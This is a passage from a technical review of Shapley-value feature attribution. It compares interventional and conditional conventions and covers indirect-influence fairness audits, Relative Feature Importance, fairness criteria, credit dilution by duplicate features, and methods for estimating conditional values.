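| Restricted to plausible inputs | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0 |
| Joint baseline | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.40, 0 |

Under the joint baseline method, lifting gets an attribution of 0.05 for the first man because men who lift well are more common in the data (probability 0.5) than men who lift poorly (0.4). The model's output is the same for both.

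Yeh and colleagues prove that theirs is the only value function that satisfies a particular set of axioms. One is a restated dummy axiom, which requires a feature to get zero credit only when changing it affects neither the model's output nor the data density. A feature the model doesn't use may therefore get credit if some of its values are more common than others. They also change the efficiency axiom, so that the scores add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ instead of a difference between two predictions. Even for a model that returns 1 for every input, the scores then have a nonzero total whenever the explained input is more or less common than the baseline.

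Multiplying the model by the data density has a serious drawback. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent features, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model. The product therefore depends only on $x_2$, so all the attribution goes to $x_2$ and none to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

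Taufiq and colleagues compared the methods on 500 simulated cases with two features whose correlation was 0.85. The model returned $x_1$ and ignored $x_2$. The interventional convention never gave $x_2$ the larger absolute score. Their own method did so in 4% of cases, a version of the joint baseline method that averages over many baselines did so in about 20%, and the conditional convention did so in more than 30%.

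They then tried a second model that gave the same outputs inside the plausible region but also depended on $x_2$ outside it. The interventional convention now gave $x_2$ the larger score in more than half of the cases, compared with about 10% for their method. They count these cases as errors because they treat the first model's interventional scores as correct for both models. That is reasonable if only behaviour on real data matters, but the second model does use $x_2$. Their method also requires the user to choose where the plausible region ends. Widening the region moves the scores towards the interventional ones and gives unlikely inputs more influence.

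### Reporting two numbers

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, acknowledge the problem of off-distribution inputs but think that interventions still give important insight into a model, for example when looking for bias. They split each conditional score into two parts. The first measures the effect of entering a feature's value into the model when it joins a coalition, without changing what one expects of the features that are still unknown. The second measures the effect of updating those expectations to reflect the new value.

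For the applicant who earns 60, the split distinguishes two models that have identical conditional scores.

| Model | Record | Entering the value | Updating expectations | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | Form | 110 | −100 | 10 |
| | Employer | −100 | 110 | 10 |
| $x_1$ | Form | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| | Employer | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The unused record in the second model gets zero in the first part of the split, as the dummy axiom would require, and its score of 10 comes entirely from its dependence on the other record. Neither part alone adds up to the full difference of 20. The split makes the conditional score easier to interpret, but calculating the 110 and −100 still requires running the model on mismatched incomes, which could not occur in real data.

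### Is extrapolation only a practical problem?

Rozenfeld replies that the conditional convention is wrong in principle, whereas the interventional one has only practical problems, namely sparse data and models that extrapolate badly. He says one can often remedy these problems at least partly, even when some combinations of feature values are impossible.

He is right about inputs that are rare but possible. A bank could collect more cases in which the two income records disagree, or decide what the score should be in such cases and train the model accordingly. More data helped in Hooker and Mentch's simulations. In a version where the two correlated features had coefficients of 0.8, larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the two features' average rank fell as the sample grew, but even with 5,000 cases it never dropped below 5, and the correct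 average was 4.

The reply is weaker for combinations that cannot occur. No amount of data will show the correct insurance premium for a ten-year-old with a driving licence, or the correct output when $x_3$ differs from $x_1x_2$. We therefore have no standard for saying that one model extrapolates better than another, yet the choice between them can change the scores for real cases from 1 and 0 to 11 and −10. The program's output for these inputs is still well defined, but whether it belongs in an explanation of a real person's prediction is a conceptual question that better extrapolation wouldn't resolve. The outlier detector poses the same difficulty, because its answers on the mixed inputs were already right.

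An unused feature has an interventional score of zero however badly the model extrapolates, so this objection applies only to the scores of features that the model uses. These include features, such as $x_2$ in the random forests, that the model uses mainly where there is no data.

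## Indirect influence as information carried by proxies

Nobody disputes that the program in the loan example ignores race. People who still want to give race credit care how much the model's outputs depend on information about race, whichever column supplies it. Researchers who audit models for discrimination developed this idea separately from SHAP, and redlining is their standard example.

### Redlining and predictability

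Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, imagine an auditor checking whether race influenced decisions on housing loans. If the lender redlines, scrambling the race column would not change the decisions, because race enters them through the postcode. Scrambling race and postcode together would reveal their combined effect, but it would destroy any legitimate information in the postcode and miss other features that act as proxies for race.

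Adler and colleagues start instead from the principle that one can estimate a feature's information content by trying to predict the feature from the remaining ones. For example, if nothing else in the data helps predict race, no proxy for it remains.

The principle comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, who wanted a mathematical counterpart to a US legal doctrine. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., the Supreme Court ruled against a company that hired people based on intelligence tests and high school diplomas. Race was not a criterion, but both qualifications were strongly correlated with it. Feldman and colleagues take the core message of the case to be that using proxies is no different from using race itself if the effect is the same. They add that such a "disparate impact" is not automatically illegal, because an employer can plead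 business necessity.

They measure predictability by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for each group. If 90% of applicants belong to one group, someone who always guesses that group is wrong only 10% of the time but has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as random guessing.

This measure is directly linked to the "80% rule", a guideline that says a selection process has disparate impact if the minority's success rate is at most 80% of the majority's. Suppose an employer hires 50% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants. Someone who guesses "majority" for everyone hired and "minority" for everyone rejected has a balanced error rate of 45%. In general, if a process breaks the rule, this way of guessing has a balanced error rate of at most $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\beta}{8}$, where $\beta$ is the minority's success rate.

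The link between disparate impact and how accurately outcomes predict group membership weakens when few people succeed. If 1% of the majority and 0.1% of the minority get the job, the majority's rate is ten times as high, yet guessing a person's group from the outcome has a balanced error rate of 49.55%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a balanced error rate close to 50% is compatible with any degree of disparate impact.

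### How the audit works

Adler and colleagues turn the principle into a measure of influence. To audit feature $i$, they alter the other features just enough that nobody can predict feature $i$ from them, and call the result the obscured data. They then run the original model on it, without retraining, and record how much accuracy it loses:

$$\text{influence}(i) = \text{accuracy on the original data} - \text{accuracy on the obscured data}.$$

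The alteration works on one feature at a time. Suppose the auditor wants to remove race from income. For each racial group, the auditor lists the incomes in order and finds the income at each quantile, such as the group's median or its top tenth. The target income at that quantile is the median of the groups' values:

$$F_{\text{target}}^{-1}(u) = \operatorname{median}_{g}\, F_g^{-1}(u),$$

where $F_g^{-1}(u)$ is the income at quantile $u$ in group $g$. Each person then receives the target income for their own quantile. A person in the top tenth of their group stays in the top tenth, but the groups now have the same distribution of incomes. Feldman and colleagues had shown that this target requires the least total movement of values. For a category such as postcode, the procedure similarly reassigns as few people as possible until the groups have the same proportions. If the audited feature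 is itself a number, such as age, the auditor first sorts it into bins and treats the bins as groups.

We can apply this to the four loan applicants, in the same two racial groups as before. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more.

| Applicant | Group | Original income, postcode | Score | Altered income, postcode | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60, North | 80 | 45, North | 65 |
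| 2 | A | 50, North | 70 | 35, South | 35 |
| 3 | B | 30, South | 30 | 45, North | 65 |
| 4 | B | 20, South | 20 | 35, South | 35 |

With two groups, the median is the midpoint, so the higher earner in each group gets 45 and the lower earner 35. The bank originally approved applicants 1 and 2, and it now approves 1 and 3. If the original decisions were all correct, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so race has an influence of 0.5. If the race column had been scrambled instead, the measured influence would have been zero.

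The procedure doesn't specify which member of each group gets the Northern postcode. If applicant 4 had received it instead of applicant 3, income alone and postcode alone would still reveal nothing about race, but the two together would identify everyone's group. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that working feature by feature is not guaranteed to remove all influence.

### What the audit found

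Their first test used 6,000 artificial cases in two classes. Feature A was the row number $i$, which determined the class, B was $2i$, and C was $-i$. The data also included a random feature and a constant. The trained decision tree had a single split, on A. A rival method by Henelius and colleagues scrambles features directly and reports the share of predictions that stay the same, so a low number means a large influence.

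| Feature | Scrambled directly | Obscured by Adler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The direct method correctly shows that the tree uses only A, and the indirect audit that B and C contain the same information. The 0.96 for the random feature is harder to justify, because the tree did not use that feature and a random number contains no information about A. Adler and colleagues reason that the feature's values identify individual rows, so an overfitted model could have used them. The lost 4% is more likely noise from altering A to remove chance differences in a finite sample.

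The same issue affects their results on real data. They trained models to predict whether each of 48,842 people in a US census dataset earned more than \$50,000. For the decision tree, scrambling sex or race changed almost no predictions, while obscuring sex changed 13% of them and obscuring race changed 8%. But obscuring the census bureau's sampling weight changed 17%, even though the tree hardly used that number and the other features predicted it poorly. Without a measure of how much change the procedure causes by chance, it's hard to know how much of the change for sex and race reflects indirect influence through proxies.

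The audit was more convincing on close proxies. Education appears in the data twice, as a category and as a number, and the audit scored both at 0.65. Direct scrambling gave them 0.98 and 0.92, because the tree could still use the other version. Marital status and relationship status, which largely determine each other, scored 0.82 and 0.84 under the audit and 0.87 and 0.99 under direct scrambling. Adler and colleagues also cite the work on Quantitative Input Influence, which identified both as proxies for sex. For a different model, that work ranked marital status first, relationship status third and sex ninth. Adler and colleagues object that this ranking does not reflect the information the three features share, though someone who wants to know which column the model relies on would see that as an advantage.

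With data on 1,000 German credit applicants, the accuracy-based ranking was mostly noise, which Adler and colleagues attribute to poor models. They therefore counted how many of the model's original predictions changed, instead of measuring accuracy against the true outcomes. Credit amount, checking account status and the number of existing credits then ranked highest for all three types of model. On records of 38,624 released prisoners, the accuracy-based rankings already agreed across the three models. Prior arrests, age at release and time served had the most influence on predictions of rearrest, and sex was among the four features with the least.

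To check the method, Adler and colleagues compared its rankings with those from a direct audit on the income, credit and prisoner data. The rank correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.66). They call this a close match, which seems generous. It is also unclear how closely the two should match, since an indirect audit is meant to differ from a direct one when there are proxies.

### From accuracy to a single prediction

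Kumar and colleagues point out that the conditional value function follows the same principle, because it credits a feature for the information it carries about the others. Sarpong and Commey therefore regard conditional scores as the natural measure of predictive importance under the observed data distribution.

The audit, however, measures a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, while a conditional score divides up one prediction and doesn't use the true outcome. Accuracy can be a poor guide to discrimination. If a bank turned down one group for no good reason, removing information about race could change many decisions and make them *more* accurate, so race would have a negative influence. Counting changed predictions, as in the credit experiment, avoids this problem.

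The other difference is that conditional scores have a fixed total. In the artificial data, A, B and C each account for nearly all of the model's accuracy above chance, so their influences under the audit add up to about three times that accuracy. Conditional scores would give each feature a third of the difference between the prediction and the average. A feature's influence under the audit therefore does not shrink when an analyst lists more copies of it.

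Some of the same researchers later extended the audit to single predictions in *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019). Their method recodes each case as the audited feature $p$ plus a set of numbers $x'$ that contain no information about $p$. A decoder reconstructs the original features from $p$ and $x'$ and passes them to the model. Changing $p$ therefore also changes all its proxies, so the ordinary SHAP score of $p$ in this combined model measures its indirect influence.

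In the loan example, one could recode each applicant as their race plus whether they are the higher or lower earner in their group. Changing applicant 1's race would then turn them into applicant 3, the higher earner in the other group, and lower the score from 80 to 30. Race would get an attribution of 25 for applicant 1, compared with 8.3 under the conditional convention and zero under the interventional one. Instead pairing the higher earner of one group with the lower earner of the other would also make $x'$ independent of race, but race would then get 27.5.

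Marx and colleagues tested the method on a model that adds two independent features, $x$ and $y$, and ignores seven others, including $2x$, $x^2$, $2y$, $y^2$ and some noise. With a recoding designed by hand, $x$ and $y$ had the same indirect influence as their unused proxies, and the noise had none. When neural networks learned the recoding, the scores were less even, and in some cases the method wrongly attributed influence to noise features. Marx and colleagues warn that these scores do not divide up the prediction, because the audit of each feature uses a different recoding.

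### Relative Feature Importance

It is also possible to measure indirect influence while giving the unused feature itself a score of zero. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, start from permutation importance, but instead of shuffling feature $j$ they draw its new values from their distribution given some chosen set of variables $G$:

$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^G = \text{error with } X_j \text{ replaced by a draw from } P(X_j \mid X_G) \;-\; \text{original error}.$$

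This is permutation importance if $G$ is empty, and the conditional version from the previous section if $G$ contains all the other features. Between these extremes, $G$ might contain only race. Replacing an applicant's income with that of a random person of the same race preserves whatever income reveals about race, so the rise in error reflects only the other information in income. If income's importance falls when we add race to $G$, part of that importance came from information income shares with race.

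The main simulation has four features. $X_1$ affects $X_2$ and $X_4$, and $X_2$ affects $X_3$. Each effect has a coefficient of 1, and the noise in each feature has variance 1, except in $X_3$, where it is 0.09. The target is $X_3 + X_4$ plus noise. A linear regression on 90,000 cases learned almost exactly this, with coefficients of 0.00 and −0.01 for $X_1$ and $X_2$. For the exact model $x_3 + x_4$ and squared error, the importance of $X_j$, for $j = 3$ or $4$, is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_G)$, which gives the following values.

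| Variables in $G$ | Importance of $X_3$ | Importance of $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.00 |
| $X_1$ | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| $X_2$ | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.18 | 2.00 |

The estimates from the simulated data follow the same pattern. $X_1$ and $X_2$ always score zero because the model doesn't use them, but putting either into $G$ lowers the scores of both $X_3$ and $X_4$. The table also shows that once $X_2$ is in $G$, adding $X_1$ still changes the score of $X_4$ but not that of $X_3$, so all the information about $X_1$ in $X_3$ comes through $X_2$.

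$G$ can also contain variables that the model never received, which is useful to an auditor who has data on race that the bank did not collect. In a second simulation, a regression gave a coefficient of 0.67 to a feature that was related to the target only through an unrecorded variable $C$. Adding $C$ to $G$ reduced that feature's importance to zero. The importance of a feature independent of $C$ did not change, and the importance of a feature related to the target both through $C$ and independently of it fell, but not to zero.

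König and colleagues prove that a feature's importance changes only if the feature and the variable added to $G$ are dependent. An unchanged importance is much weaker evidence that they are independent, because the model may fit poorly or the error measure may be insensitive to the dependence. The method also has the problem of off-distribution inputs whenever $G$ leaves out features that are related to $X_j$.

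This method weakens one argument for the conditional convention. An auditor can agree that proxies matter, measure their effect, and still report that the unused feature has no importance of its own. Redlining shows that an audit needs to measure indirect influence, but it does not have to use race's Shapley value to do so.

### Resolving variables

Some routes from a protected attribute to a decision may be acceptable. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) discuss a case at Berkeley, where the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute affects it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. An applicant's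 choice of department is a resolving variable if we accept it as a legitimate reason for a different outcome.

They describe two attitudes an auditor might take. A sceptic objects to every causal path from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. A benevolent auditor allows every path unless it passes through a designated proxy, such as the applicant's name. Leaving the name out of the model would satisfy the benevolent auditor, provided the name has not affected the other features. It would not if, say, teachers had given lower grades to pupils with certain names and the model used those grades.

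Relative Feature Importance can express the sceptic's rule statistically. An analyst first puts the resolving variable into $G$, then adds the protected attribute and checks whether importance falls further. In the simulation, if $X_2$ is a resolving variable, the influence of $X_1$ is acceptable through $X_3$ but not through $X_4$.

No calculation can determine which variables are resolving. In the loan example, the earlier randomization test attributed 20 points of the gap between the racial groups to postcode and 30 to income. Someone who regards income as a legitimate criterion would object only to the 20 points from postcode, while someone who thinks the difference in incomes itself results from discrimination would object to all 50.

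Even when people agree on the resolving variables, the data may not be enough to determine whether there is unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and best possible prediction, even though only one structure involves unresolved discrimination. Conditional scores and Relative Feature Importance depend only on the model and that distribution, so they would be identical for both structures.

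### Fairness criteria as kinds of irrelevance

Much of the disagreement over race's score comes from different views of what fairness requires. Raskutti and colleagues treat each common fairness criterion as requiring the protected attribute $A$ to be irrelevant in a particular sense. Here $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction and $Y$ is the true outcome.

| Criterion | Condition | Kind of irrelevance |
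|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\hat Y \perp A$ | Statistical |
| Equalized odds | $\hat Y \perp A \mid Y$ | Statistical, given the outcome |
| Equality of opportunity | $\hat Y \perp A \mid Y = 1$ | Statistical, among positive outcomes |
| Proxy fairness, for feature $X_j$ | $X_j \perp A \mid X_{-j}$ | Statistical, with $A$ as the target |
| Individual fairness | $\partial f / \partial A = 0$ at each case | Functional, near one input |
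| Counterfactual fairness | $P(\hat Y \mid do(A = a))$ is the same for every $a$ | Causal |

The entry for individual fairness matches the original idea only loosely, since that idea is that similar people should get similar predictions, whatever the difference between them. Their list doesn't include a simple ban on using an attribute, but such a ban corresponds to their global functional null, which defines an unused feature.

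A model can satisfy a ban on using race without satisfying demographic parity, and vice versa. The loan model obeys the ban, but the two groups' average scores are 75 and 25, so it violates parity. If the bank adds 50 points to the score of everyone in the second group, both groups then have scores of 80 and 70. The model now satisfies parity exactly, but only by using race, which violates the ban.

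An interventional score of zero is therefore the right result for someone checking compliance with a ban, although zeros for a few cases do not prove compliance. Neither the interventional score nor the conditional score can test for parity. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, consider a feature $X_1$ that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, a protected attribute equal to $X_1^2$, and a linear model that uses only $X_1$. As in the earlier example of a feature and its square, the attribute scores zero for every case under both conventions. Yet if the model returns $x_1$ and a bank approves everyone above 1.5, the bank approves half of the people whose attribute is 4 and none of those whose attribute is 1.

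### Equal treatment

Mougan and colleagues conclude that an auditor should examine the scores of all the features the model uses, not the score of the protected attribute. They say a model achieves "equal treatment" if the whole set of scores is statistically independent of the attribute. To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from the scores of the other features. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the inspector does no better than chance.

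Equal treatment implies demographic parity. A person's scores add up to their prediction minus the average prediction, so if the scores are independent of the group, the prediction is too. The converse fails because group differences in the scores can cancel when the scores are added. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$. In one group $X_1$ averages 2 and $X_2$ averages −2, and in the other group the two features swap distributions. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but the interventional score of $X_1$ averages 2 in one group and −2 in the other.

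In their simulations, the protected attribute was correlated with one feature, $X_3$, and the model did not receive the attribute. The inspector detected unequal treatment when the target depended on $X_3$, with an AUC that rose with the correlation, but its AUC stayed close to 0.5 when the target did not depend on $X_3$. In the second case, an inspector that used the input data instead of the scores falsely detected unequal treatment, because the data contained a proxy that was not useful for predicting the target. The predictability test of Feldman and colleagues would make the same error, since it measures what any model could do with the data rather than what a particular model does.

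On US census income data, inspectors could distinguish racial groups better from the scores than from the predictions, and education contributed most. The choice of convention hardly mattered in a comparison of two groups on four census tasks with linear models. That isn't surprising, because for such models both kinds of score are weighted sums of the same features, and a linear inspector can extract much the same information from either.

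The name is misleading, however. A bank that scored everyone by income alone, using the same formula, would fail the test if the racial groups had different incomes. Many people would say the bank was treating the groups equally, even though their results differed.

### False alarms and the auditors' replies

Critics of the conditional convention, such as Merrick and Taly, find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model ignores. The practical worry is a false alarm like the one in Sundararajan and Najmi's hypothetical fairness review, which would wrongly accuse the bank.

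A nonzero indirect influence score for an attribute doesn't show that the model exploits it. Two banks could have the same applicants and use the same formula, based on income and postcode, for different reasons. One might have chosen postcode because property values affect its losses, and the other to keep out one racial group. Race would get the same score at both banks, because the score depends only on the formula and the distribution of applicants.

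Adler and colleagues answer part of this. They argue that if the groups differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the classifier, its outputs will hardly change under the audit. They call this "sensitivity to irrelevance" and consider it an important property of a good audit. Conditional scores behave similarly in the simulation by Mougan and colleagues. When the model ignores $X_3$, the protected attribute is independent of everything the model uses and scores zero. So correlation with some feature in the data is not enough to produce credit. But this reply does not help with race in the loan example, because race is correlated with postcode and income, which the model does use. Noise in the audit's results also makes small influences hard to trust.

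Feldman and colleagues would accept that the two banks get the same score and say this is not a fault. Their certification test deliberately leaves out the decision-maker's intentions, because under the Griggs doctrine a neutral rule can be unlawful whatever the motive. The difference between the banks would matter later, when each tried to show a business need for the postcode. On this view, a nonzero score for race is a reason to ask for a justification, and it is a false alarm only if someone treats it as proof that the model uses race or that the lender meant to discriminate.

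This argument supports measuring indirect influence, but it gives weaker support for doing so with conditional Shapley values. An auditor can find out whether the loan model has unequal results by comparing the groups' average scores directly. The auditor then needs to know which features produce the gap. Including race as a player takes credit away from postcode and income, which hides how much each of them contributes. Randomizing one input at a time, or checking which features lose importance when race is added to $G$, would identify the features that the bank has to justify.

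## Which variables are allowed to receive credit

Many variables besides race carry information about the loan model's score even though the model ignores them. An applicant's surname, first language and old school might help predict their postcode or income. Under the conditional convention, each could receive credit even if the bank has never recorded it, because the calculation requires only the variable's relationship to the model's inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that the set of candidates is therefore arbitrarily large, and that someone has to decide which ones count as players.

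Almost any variable can receive credit when the worth of a coalition is how well its members predict the target. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) states that a feature then gets zero only if it is independent of both the target and all the other features. This is slightly too strong, because star sign and month of birth are related to each other, but both get zero if they carry no information about anything that matters to the target. Still, zeros are rare in data about people, because few facts about a person are completely unrelated to where they live or what they earn.

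### An exact copy

Because conditional scores must add up to a fixed total, adding a feature can change every feature's score. Kumar and colleagues worked out the simplest case, in which an analyst has listed two features, $A$ and $B$, and adds a third, $C$, that always equals $B$. Knowing $B$, $C$ or both then gives the same information.

Let $\Delta(A,\emptyset)$ be what $A$ adds when nothing else is known, and $\Delta(A,B)$ what it adds when $B$ is already known. $A$ comes first in two of the six possible orders and adds $\Delta(A,\emptyset)$. In the other four, $B$ or its copy is already there, so $A$ adds $\Delta(A,B)$. $B$ adds something only if it arrives before $C$, which happens in two orders where $B$ comes first and one where it comes straight after $A$. Therefore

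$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\Delta(A,\emptyset) + \tfrac23\Delta(A,B), \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13\Delta(B,\emptyset) + \tfrac16\Delta(B,A).$$

If the list contains only $A$ and $B$, all four weights are $\tfrac12$.

Suppose the model returns 1 if $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. $A$ and $B$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both are 1 in the explained input. The expected output is $\tfrac14$ with nothing known, $\tfrac12$ with one of them known, and 1 with both known. Each feature adds $\tfrac14$ if it becomes known first and $\tfrac12$ if it becomes known second.

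| Feature | Score with $A$ and $B$ listed | Score with $A$, $B$ and $C$ listed |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 3/8 | 5/12 |
| $B$ | 3/8 | 1/6 |
| $C$ | – | 1/6 |

Together $B$ and $C$ get $\tfrac13$, which is less than the $\tfrac38$ that $B$ had by itself. $A$ gains the difference of $\tfrac1{24}$, although the model and the explained input have not changed.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that listing the copy changes $A$'s score by $\tfrac16[\Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A,\emptyset)]$. The copy makes it more likely that $B$'s information is already known when $A$ is added. This raises $A$'s score if $A$ contributes more once $B$ is known, as it does here, and lowers it if $A$ contributes less. In the loan example, race acts as a copy of the postcode, and income contributes less once the postcode is known, so listing race lowered income's score.

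Kumar and colleagues say that $B$'s score in the shorter list equals neither its score in the longer list nor the total for $B$ and $C$. But it does equal that total if $A$ adds the same amount before and after $B$. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses a model of this sort, $X_1 + X_3$, where $X_2$ always equals $X_3$. If $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, they score $\tfrac12$ each when both are 1. Adding $X_2$ to the list leaves $X_1$ at $\tfrac12$ and gives the two copies $\tfrac14$ each, so $X_1$ looks twice as important as $X_3$, although the model treats them alike. *Shapley Sets* says the copies score more than $X_1$, which is wrong for these probabilities.

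Exact or nearly exact copies are common in ordinary data. *What makes you unique?* (2021), which derives the same weights for a different Shapley measure, gives the examples of a column accidentally pasted in twice and a customer's email address and mobile number.

### Dilution

Each copy of a feature gets less credit as the number of copies grows. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider a target equal to $\beta X_1$ plus noise, where $X_1$ has variance 1 and is one of $d$ features that are always equal. They measure a feature's importance over the whole population by how much it reduces the squared error of the best prediction. Each feature gets $\beta^2/d$, so with enough copies $X_1$ can seem unimportant however large $\beta$ is. This is the population version of the result by Mohseni and colleagues that each of $m$ equivalent records gets $1/m$ of the credit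 for a single prediction.

If the model also uses another variable, the copies' combined share can shrink as well. The scores are as follows for the example where the model returns 1 only if $A$ and $B$ are both 1.

| Columns equal to $B$, including $B$ | $A$ | Each such column | All such columns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 0.027 | 0.273 |

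The copies' combined share approaches 0.25, the amount $B$ adds when nothing else is known, because with enough copies at least one almost always comes before $A$.

Dilution can also reverse a ranking. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) use a target that is 1 if $f_1$ is 1 and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is 1. The worth of a coalition is the information it gives about the target. The Shapley values are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 each for $f_2$ and $f_3$. Adding three copies of $f_1$ lowers its value to 0.15 and raises those of $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18. Catav and colleagues give the example of a scientist who suspects that a biological mechanism causes a disease, and who makes each protein connected with it look less important by measuring more of them.

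Their remedy is to score a feature by the most it adds to any coalition, whereas Zheng and Raskutti use the minimum to detect redundancy. Copying a feature then doesn't change the scores, but the scores no longer split a total among the features. In this example they are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25, more than the 0.95 bits of information available.

*groupShapley* (2021) keeps the total by treating related features as one player. Grouping $B$ with $C$ restores the two-player game, so $A$ and the group get $\tfrac38$ each. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value for correlated features. It divides the credit between groups and then within each group, so $B$ and $C$ would get $\tfrac3{16}$ each. Grouping works well for exact copies, but for features with a correlation of 0.6, someone still has to decide whether they belong together. Putting race and postcode in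 one group would hide the distinction an auditor cares about.

*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) describes another approach, which selects the variables needed to predict the target and gives all the others zero. This stops an analyst from changing the scores by adding proxies, but only because proxies get no credit. It also requires a unique smallest set of sufficient variables, which doesn't exist when $B$ and $C$ are exact copies, because either would do equally well.

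### Two audits of one model

Kumar and colleagues consider a case where $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. For the same model and the same person, the sensitive attribute gets half of the total credit if an auditor lists only $A$ and $B$, but two ninths if the auditor lists all three. Both results are correct. If a regulator set a limit on the score of a sensitive attribute, a company could get below it by adding columns to the audit, without changing the model.

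This cannot happen under the interventional convention, because listing an unused feature leaves the other scores unchanged, as in the loan example. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) calls this property of the Shapley value "Null Player Out", and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that it holds however many null players one adds. If the model reads $B$ and ignores $C$, the scores are $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac38$ and 0, and a hundred more copies would also get 0.

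Interventional scores still depend on how a programmer divides information among the inputs that the model does use. Suppose the program now checks that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all 1. Its output stays the same for every real case, but the interventional scores become $\tfrac13$ for $A$ and $\tfrac5{24}$ each for $B$ and $C$. These scores depend partly on off-distribution inputs in which $B$ and $C$ differ.

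Attribution scores also depend on how the analyst encodes a feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income classifier fixed but replaced each person's age with the median of their age band, using 12 bands. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. Encoding White people in the same category as either Black or Asian people could reduce race's importance to almost zero. Auditors using either convention need to report how they defined the features, but only the conditional convention makes the scores depend on columns the model ignores.

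### Estimating the conditional values

A longer list of features also makes the scores harder to compute, because each coalition needs its own conditional distribution and $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. For example, 14 features form 16,384 coalitions, and 30 form more than a billion.

Averaging over matching rows avoids modelling these distributions, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that it gives all features equal scores when every value in the explained input is unique in the data. This is another case of dilution, because each value identifies the row and therefore all the other values in it, so the columns behave like copies of one another even if they are independent in the population.

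Counting similar rows as matches helps, but the result depends on how similar they must be. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, point out that if every row counts as similar, the method gives the interventional values. In their experiments, methods that assumed a particular form for the distribution were the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. When the distribution was unknown, flexible generative models worked better, as did regressions similar in form to the model being explained. These regressions predict the model's output from the known features alone. Fitting one for each coalition worked well but was slow.

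Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, sped up this calculation with TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table as input and predicts a missing column without further training, so it can handle each coalition in turn. On abalone data with eight features, it had a 3.3% lower error than the previous best method and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours. On census data with 14 features, it took three days instead of 35, with a slightly higher error. The older methods ran on ordinary processors and TabPFN ran on a graphics card, so some of the speedup comes from the hardware.

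TabPFN did less well when the model being explained had abrupt jumps. When that model was a random forest predicting wine quality, TabPFN's lowest error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forest regressions and 0.145 when the dependence between features was ignored. The number of coalitions still doubles with each added feature.

Known relationships between columns can reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives a loan example in which an applicant's age determines their life stage, so adding life stage to a coalition that already includes age changes nothing. One such rule removes a quarter of the coalitions. Lee and colleagues also warn that errors in an estimated conditional distribution directly affect the scores.

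Gnasso samples feature orders at random instead of going through every coalition, and provides confidence intervals for the global conditional measure. With five independent features and 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and more data did not fix the problem. Gnasso recommends grouping such features or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data. The intervals are least reliable for close proxies, which are the features at issue in the indirect influence debate.

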